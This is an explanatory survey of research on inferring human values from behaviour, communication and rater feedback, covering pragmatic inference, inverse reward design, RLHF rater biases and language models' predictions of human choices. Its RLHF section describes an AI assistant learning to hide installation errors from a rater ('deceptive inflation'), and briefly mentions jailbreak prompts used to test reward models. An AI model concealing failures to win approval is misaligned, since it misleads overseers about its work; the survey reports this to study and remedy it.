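Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use only one word. The table gives the probability of each word when α is 1.

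| Object he means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If he says "blue", the literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. The pragmatic listener reasons that he would say "blue" with probability 1/2 if he meant the blue square, but only 1/3 if he meant the circle, because then he would probably say "circle". This listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60%. With a more careful speaker (α = 2), the probability rises to 71%. The result also depends on the prior. If the circle is twice as likely to attract attention as the blue square, the listener with α = 1 gives the blue square only 43%.

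Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people, who bet on words or objects in scenes like this one. One group, the speakers, bet on which word they would use for a given object. A second group knew only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and their bets on the objects supplied the prior. A third group, the listeners, knew the word and bet on which object it referred to. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. The listeners' correlation falls to 0.87 when the cases where the model was certain of the answer are excluded. That is still a close match, but the game was a very simple form of communication.

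### Showing and doing

A demonstration can work like a word. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper, compare it to teaching someone about even numbers. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but 2, 18 and 202 would teach the idea much better. Their model of a teacher chooses demonstrations according to what an ordinary IRL observer would infer from them:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

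In their first experiment, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner who saw their moves could work out where the goal was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that one route would make the goal clearer than another. People whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

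The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task.

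Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm. It learned the rewards better from showing, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task. Teaching helped, but it required little sacrifice in this experiment. Extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups earned about the same. By contrast, a driver who circled a roundabout several times to show that she liked it would lose time.

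*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) added a robot that expects this sort of help. It used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced in 2016. In this game, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. She therefore has a reason to make her goal clear, and the robot has a reason to work out what she is trying to convey.

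In one simulation, a person wants to make soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A standard IRL observer assumes she acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, so it doesn't take her waiting as a correction. From the same actions, a robot that expects her to teach it infers that she would have chopped the spinach if she had wanted salad, and it switches to soup.

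Fisac and colleagues also simulated a person and a robot cooking together in a kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal. In the middle column, the person ignores the robot's beliefs and the robot uses standard IRL. In the last column, the person takes the robot's beliefs into account, and the robot assumes that she does.

| Person's choices | Standard IRL | Teaching and pragmatic inference |
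| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the simulated person follows exactly the model that the robot uses to interpret her, and she always knows what the robot believes. She and the robot must also share a convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is to press the button that matches the object's colour, but the reverse works equally well if both follow it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and the model doesn't explain how they do so.

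### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

A robot may not know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to miss that a person is teaching or to assume wrongly that she is. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and a robot literal if it assumes she is doing so. A pedagogic person tries to teach a literal robot about her goal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is trying to teach.

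In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, which is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If grass is allowed, the literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while the pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. When someone uses the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while the pedagogic robot is certain of it. The average log losses are as follows.

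| Person | Robot | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Infinite |

The last value is infinite because the pedagogic robot sometimes gives the truth a probability of zero.

Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds, allowing for ties, in any game where the person and the robot have the same payoff. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so replacing her with a literal person can't improve it further. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can do no better with her. The proof doesn't establish how big the differences are.

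To find out, they ran both robots on the human demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

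One reason is that some people who try to teach still act much as they would without an audience. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the other condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. That was still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

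A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan also offer a small mathematical example, with nine people, two possible goals and three actions, in which the model that predicts actions better is worse at inferring goals. A model that reproduces the frequency of every action exactly assigns the people's true goals a combined probability of 0.125, while a less accurate model assigns them 0.148.

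However, the observer in this example assumes that the two goals are equally common, although six of the nine people have the same goal. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. The less accurate model did better only because its error happened to offset the mistake in the prior. The experiment is more worrying because the robot's prior was reasonable and better predictions still didn't help.

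### The reward function as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot is also telling it what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function she writes, called a proxy, as evidence about the true reward function. In the paper's example, she wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her proxy contains no penalty for driving through it. A robot that takes the proxy literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

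Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that the engineer tends to write proxies that work well in the environment she has in mind, called the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V) / Z

V is the average true reward that a robot following the proxy would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing proxies. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the proxies she could have written.

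The robot can't leave out Z, because Z depends on the true reward function. Suppose the engineer can choose between two proxies, one leading to behaviour A and the other to behaviour B, and she chooses the first. Under one candidate for the true reward function, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Under another, both are worth 5. With β = 1 and no Z, the first candidate would score 2.7 and the second 148, simply because the second gives both behaviours a high value. Dividing by Z gives the first candidate a likelihood of 0.73 and the second a likelihood of 0.5, since an engineer who valued both behaviours equally would choose at random.

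There may be infinitely many possible proxies, and finding V for each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot considers only a random sample of proxies. In the other, it computes how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the proxy, treats this behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it, and runs standard IRL. The more reliable the robot assumes the engineer to be, the more demonstrations it assumes she gave.

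The training environment contains no lava, so the proxy is equally probable under true reward functions that differ only in how they value lava. Reading the proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. If the training environment had contained lava, the lack of a penalty would have been good evidence that the engineer didn't mind it, just as a friend who doesn't say she ate all the cookies probably left some.

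A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing one would save it 2 units of travel. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing gives a net loss of 8 units, so the robot goes round.

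They tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In one test, the robot could recognise lava, but its proxy reward was designed for an environment without any. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both tests, a robot using IRD entered the lava much less often than one that followed the proxy literally.

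In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and received each square as a list of 50 numbers. IRD still worked nearly as well when the engineer had fitted the proxy directly to these numbers. Both the IRD robot and the robot that took the proxy literally did worse when the proxy depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong because the program sometimes classified lava as the target. IRD had difficulty because the training behaviour now depended on these labels, which aren't a linear function of the numbers. It had to find a linear reward function that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that function.

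A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid good things that its designer didn't think of, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer instead. They assumed that designers make only random errors, and they didn't test the method on real designers. A designer who always underestimates how long a robot will take would mislead it, just as a biased demonstrator misleads a noisy-rational observer.

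The robot also has to know what the engineer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes several things as known, including the proxies she could have written and how the robot would behave under each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes her job easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot then treats each one as evidence about a single true reward function. Using several environments also gives the robot information about more situations, but not about those nobody thought of.

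### One choice model for many kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* puts demonstrations, instructions, proxies and other kinds of feedback into the same formula. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" translates each option into robot behaviour:

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the behaviour it stands for)

| Feedback | Person's options | What each option stands for |
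| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Two behaviours | That behaviour |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stops, or carries on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she might give | An equal mix of the behaviours that obey it |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy she might write | The robot's behaviour in training |
| Praise or criticism | Either one | What the robot did, or what she had expected |
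| State of a room | Every state it could be in | An equal mix of the past actions that would lead to it |

The robot's inference depends on what else the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But if the person had wanted that, she would have told it to stand still, so the robot should infer that she wants it to go somewhere by land. The paper describes this reasoning as equivalent to the RSA model. The structure is the same, but Frank and Goodman's speaker tries to convey information, while the person here tries to get the robot to behave well.

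A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and it can choose which kind to ask for next. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were most useful when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If she turns the robot off when she could have corrected it, its plan was probably very bad.

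But the robot usually has to guess what the options were, and Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong guess can reverse what it learns. Multiplying probabilities also treats a person's errors as independent, so if every evening the smoker switches off a machine that locks up his cigarettes, the robot becomes more confident each time that he wants to smoke. The shared formula makes different kinds of feedback easier to combine, but it accounts for bias no better than standard IRL does.

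### Instructions and descriptions

Language can tell a machine about choices that haven't come up yet. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using the example of an expert teaching someone to gather mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction, by telling the learner to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, by saying that blue mushrooms are bad.

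Which is better depends on how many choices the learner will make before getting more advice. If this number is H, the average value of what the expert says is

value = (1/H) × benefit now + (1 − 1/H) × average benefit later

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 units now and nothing later, while a description is worth 1 unit for every choice. The instruction is better for a single choice, the two are equal over two choices, and the description is better over three or more. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, an expert with a short horizon spoke about a mushroom in front of the learner. With a longer horizon, the expert described the colour that mattered most for future choices, even if no mushroom of that colour was present.

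A pragmatic learner can use this to infer more than the words literally mean. An instruction to pick one mushroom is evidence about the features that make it better than the others. A description is evidence that the feature mentioned matters more than those left out. The learner can go wrong by misjudging H, because an expert who describes only the mushrooms in front of him may not mention the most important colour. Sumers and colleagues therefore had the learner infer H along with the rewards, which made mistakes less damaging. In an online experiment, their model predicted how people spoke, and the pragmatic learner inferred the rewards people were trying to communicate.

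In this setting, each choice stands alone, so the learner doesn't have to plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combined language with the inverse planning of the maze studies. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that a person plans for herself and the robot together, follows her part of the plan, and mentions a few important steps. A language model estimates how likely she is to express those steps in the words she used. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to infer her likely goals from her words and actions, and chooses the action that minimises the expected cost of reaching her goal.

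If a person asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS can infer which one she means from the direction she is walking. If she asks for one red key but her goal lies behind two red doors, it can fetch two. If she has put three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, it can bring three of each.

The robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the human's plan. If it has been standing still and assumes she intended this, it will conclude that she has a goal she needs no help with. CLIPS avoids this mistake by updating its beliefs only on her words and actions.

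Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and compared it with the judgments of 100 people. In the table, the third column gives the share of chosen keys and doors that were correct, and the last column gives the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Correct choices of help | Plan length |
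| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Efficient literal reading | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

CLIPS's inferences about goals correlated with people's average judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.74 for inferences from words alone and 0.15 from actions alone. CLIPS also did best on 25 problems in a simulated household, where it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

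The comparison between versions of CLIPS is good evidence that words and actions are more useful together. We can't infer much about later models from the comparison with GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. The researchers also wrote the problems to include ambiguous instructions, and CLIPS helped a simulated person who followed a joint plan. CLIPS considered every possible goal in turn, which wouldn't work with a long list of goals, and it couldn't ask questions.

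### Rational communication in place of rational action

One could object that these methods assume people communicate rationally, and most of them also assume people act rationally. The person in CLIPS follows the Boltzmann rule when she plans, and the teacher in *Showing versus Doing* expects her audience to interpret her as a Boltzmann-rational agent. Milli and Dragan raise a similar objection when they warn researchers not to trade the problem of specifying an objective for the problem of specifying a human.

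The assumption about communication has better support in one respect. The maze experiments tested only what observers expect, but Frank and Goodman also tested speakers, and Ho and colleagues tested demonstrators. Both studies found that people adapt to an audience roughly as the models predict. A willing teacher can also provide evidence that ordinary behaviour would not reveal, such as whether tiles she has no need to cross are safe.

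However, the results with real teachers show that a roughly correct model of the person may not be good enough. A pragmatic observer draws stronger conclusions from the same evidence, so errors in its model can do more harm. Communication can also fail because two people perceive a situation differently. *Show or Tell?* reports that such differences affected teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, though demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information. Similar differences may arise between a person and a robot with unfamiliar sensors.

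Even perfect communication conveys only what the speaker wants to convey. The RSA speaker always wants the listener to identify the right object, but a smoker who is ashamed of his habit may tell his doctor that he smokes less than he does. Even if the smoker is honest, a pragmatic listener could understand his morning and evening requests perfectly and still need a model of his biases to choose between them.

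Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach rather than giving them more elaborate models of teachers. People may find it easier to understand a simple robot that takes them literally, and so be able to adjust their demonstrations to suit it. The standard algorithm that learned better from showing is evidence for this approach, although its teachers were thinking of a human partner and knew exactly which tiles were safe.

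## Models of human bias in the training of language models

Most chatbots learn what people want from raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The method has the same problem as IRL, because a rater's choice depends on her mistakes as well as her values.

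### Comparisons as Boltzmann choices

Developers usually assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this is the Boltzmann rule with two options. The probability of choosing the better answer therefore depends only on β and the gap between the two answers' rewards. Developers train the reward model to give the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

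Suppose β = 1 and every rater gives an answer one extra unit of value for sounding confident. If a confident answer and a plain one are equally good, raters will choose the confident one 73% of the time. The formula turns 73% back into a gap of one unit, so the reward model learns that confidence is worth one unit. More raters would only make this estimate more precise. If the plain answer is better by half a unit, raters will still choose the confident one 62% of the time. Fitting β to each type of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues did, changes the size of the inferred gap but not which answer is inferred to be better.

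Training then exaggerates the error. Developers normally penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the ideal result of this trade-off in *KTO*:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, an advantage of half a unit multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 148. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often will now give the worse one more than 99% of the time, even though raters chose it only 62% of the time.

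The extra unit might not be a mistake, since some people may like a confident tone. Their comparisons would look the same as those of raters who are biased towards it, so a developer who wants to correct for the bias has to assume something about how raters make mistakes.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may judge well but not know everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* models a rater who sees only part of the system's behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and applies the Boltzmann rule to the reward she expects under that belief.

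In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that it skipped a program or that it hid a failed installation. Suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 units, skipping the program 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −10. When the rater sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

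| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the program | 0 | −2 |
| Installs it and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides any errors | −2 | 2 |

Standard training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation" because the assistant makes the rater overestimate its work. The rater's choices would discourage it only if she thought a hidden failure was more likely than not.

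A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, "overjustification". The assistant may produce a long log that she doesn't want to read, because she would otherwise assume it had done nothing. The paper proves that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any worse policy that standard training prefers over the best policy must show at least one of these two problems in comparison with it.

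The proposed remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the formula. The researchers tested this on four versions of the installation task, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for her beliefs found it in three of the four versions. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because her choices were also consistent with other reward functions. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her choices can't show how she would value each case separately.

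If the rater's choices are enough to identify her values, a small enough error in what developers assume she believes causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors. But developers would still need to know roughly what raters believe, and according to the paper, nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system's behaviour.

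Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct. Each feature has a value to the rater, and she adds up these values according to how strongly she believes each feature is present:

rater's score = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

true value = sum of (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

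In 2017, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. An observer who knows that these raters believed the hand was holding the ball can treat their approval as evidence that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

The same method could correct for the confident tone if raters prefer it because they mistake confidence for accuracy. Suppose a rater believes that every confident answer to a hard question is correct, and scores such answers 1. That score might reflect the value of correctness, of confidence or of both. If she also gives 1 to a plain answer that she can check and knows is correct, then correctness is worth 1 to her and confidence is worth nothing. The observer can infer that a confident wrong answer is worth 0, although she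 would give it 1. In general, her scores are enough to infer what she values if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believes are present in the behaviours she sees.

Developers don't have a list of raters' features, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model could replace the true one. It has to be flexible enough to represent any values and scores the true model allows, but restricted enough that the scores determine the values. In one example, a hand has to press a button on a small grid, and the rater can't see whether the hand and button are in the upper or lower row. If the model allows her to value mirror images differently, her scores can't determine her values, because a bonus for one arrangement and an equal penalty for its mirror image cancel out in them. Adding the assumption that she doesn't care about orientation removes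 this ambiguity.

For realistic tasks, they suggest building the stand-in from a large AI model's internal representations. This would work if the rater's features and beliefs can be expressed as weighted sums of the AI model's. Their paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't test the idea on a language model or human raters. It also assumes that people can give exact scores to what they see, and such scores are much more informative than choices between two answers.

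### Differences among raters

Raters also differ from one another, and developers usually pool their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her instructions or a passing error of judgment.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and may mention a grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 unit because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 units on average, but 80% of them prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

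Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, that is, by the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like independent random noise of the same kind on every answer. The bias towards confidence doesn't meet this condition, because it always favours confident answers.

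They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. For example, if the low-income students gained only 2 units from hearing about the grant, they would make the same choices, but mentioning it would now lower the average value by 0.4 units. Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Borda count does for voters in an election.

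Distributional preference learning, their partial remedy, gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. They tested the method on a public dataset of real human comparisons, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed. They then checked whether the model ranked safe answers above harmful ones for "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The table shows the results for one of two versions of the method.

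| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, near-worst score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of possible scores for each answer didn't by itself reduce the reward model's preference for harmful answers. The preference fell only when the researchers also ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges, because a harmful answer may be very helpful but also has a very low possible score. This is a useful result from real data, but it concerns the reward model's rankings, not a finished chatbot.

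The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which is much easier to detect than a shared psychological bias. The method can show developers where raters disagree, but it would miss an error they all make. If every rater overvalues confidence by one unit, for example, the range of scores won't get wider.

### A training objective from prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues began with a bias that psychologists had already measured. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. In a 1992 study, the median participant's values followed this rule:

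value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

A gain of $100 is then worth about 58 units, while a loss of $100 is worth about −129.

Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted this rule into a training objective, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. An answer's reward, r, is the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it, and the reference point, z, measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour overall. Training tries to maximise

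value of a good answer = G × S(r − z)

value of a bad answer = L × S(z − r)

S is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, and G and L set the relative importance of good and bad answers.

KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. This held for models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, even though KTO used only the labels. In one experiment, KTO raised the score on a test of school mathematics to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO.

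This is good evidence that KTO is a useful training method, but weak evidence that it models raters' biases correctly. By default, G and L are equal, which leaves out loss aversion. When the researchers gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the 2.25 in the gambling study, the mathematics score fell to 47.0% and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They recommend giving good answers somewhat more weight in most cases.

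The reference point and the S-shaped curve helped, but possibly for reasons unrelated to human psychology. Because the curve is flat at the ends, an answer with an extreme reward has little effect on training, which limits the damage from a wrong label. The researchers trained on existing feedback datasets and took the general shape of the curve from the theory, so they never measured whether the raters were loss-averse. *MR-Align* (2025) later used KTO to make reasoning models more factual, which doesn't require the psychological assumption to be true either.

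The models of Evans and colleagues are meant to correct for a bias. KTO instead trains a chatbot to produce answers that a biased person would value, so a better model of the bias would make the chatbot cater to it more precisely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues show why comparisons can't reveal these values. If every answer to a question became 5 units better, a rater would choose between them in the same way. But if her reference point stayed the same, answers that had felt like losses might now feel like gains.

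### How well language models predict human choices

Language models learn from a lot of writing by and about people, so they might already contain a good model of human error. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They used data on people's choices between pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The second option has a higher expected value ($6), but many people would take the $5.

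Five language models predicted people's choices in 9,831 of these problems. The table shows how closely the predictions they made after reasoning matched people's real choices and the rule of always picking the higher expected value.

| Predictions by | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
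| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because both the rule and these predictions pick one gamble, while the human data record the share of people who chose each. But the results were similar when the models predicted that share. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

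Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular item. For instance, giving up two other sweets for a red one is better evidence of liking red sweets than giving up only one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks. People's rankings were also very close to those of a noisy-rational model.

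The models therefore resembled human observers much more than human demonstrators. Baker's maze experiments left this distinction open. It matters for anyone using a language model to interpret behaviour, because GPT-4o's inferences about what a choice reveals could match people's almost perfectly and still rest on the same mistaken assumption that others choose rationally. The study didn't include people's predictions of choices in the same gambles, but earlier research found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really are.

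All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer ones, mainly by giving them the choices to make themselves:

- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested distorted probabilities more than people did. GPT and Gemini models avoided risk more than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought it.
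- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Inducing emotions in them shifted their choices in the same direction as people's.
- *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which included GPT-5.1, found that most models had attitudes to risk similar to people's, but that people were far less consistent when they faced losses than when they faced gains.
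- Bini and Jin (2026), in a working paper with two colleagues, report that more advanced models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but often give the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

These results don't support a simple trend towards either rationality or human bias, and they don't show whether the newer models can predict people. In 2024, GPT-4o was about as rational when it chose for itself as when it predicted others, but how a model chooses need not match how it predicts others will choose. An economist, for example, may choose gambles by expected value while knowing that her customers don't.

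### Training on human choices

Researchers can improve predictions of human behaviour by training models directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human behaviour remarkably well, but disputes the claim that this makes it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people, so its accuracy is little evidence of how people think.

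Even a much simpler model can predict choices without human-like thinking. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small language model trained on the kind of arithmetic needed to value a gamble or a delayed reward. Its internal representations predicted people's choices best when the numbers in its training data were distributed as they are in everyday life. The model can help predict that someone will take a smaller reward now over a larger one later, but it doesn't show whether the person would endorse that choice.

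A model like Centaur might serve as the missing planner for learning values. It takes a description of an experiment as input rather than a reward function, but many of these descriptions include something like a reward function because they explain how participants can earn points or money. An observer could describe several possible goals, use the model to predict how a person with each goal would act, and then apply Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal is given what someone did.

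In the smoker's case, suppose the model predicts that a man who wants to smoke does so on 95% of evenings, and that a man who wants to quit but struggles with cravings smokes on 80%. Ten evenings of smoking would then favour the view that he wants to smoke by only about 5.6 to 1, compared with about 22,000 to 1 under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Other evidence, such as the packet the smoker throws away each morning, could then easily reverse the conclusion.

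This would be a great improvement, but only if the two percentages are right. To learn them from data, researchers would need the same kind of labels that Schwarzer and colleagues' method requires, and experiments with points and money don't supply those labels. If the training data contain only what smokers did, the model can predict the next cigarette perfectly without learning how the two kinds of smoker differ.

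The alternative is to keep writing explicit models of particular limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who do as well as they can with an imperfect memory, which could help with Steinhardt and Evans's example of the man who keeps resetting his passwords. An observer using this model has reason to think that he forgets them, whereas a purely predictive model could forecast every reset without showing whether he forgets his passwords or enjoys resetting them. However, the method assumes that the person and the observer know how the environment works, and the researchers say that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.
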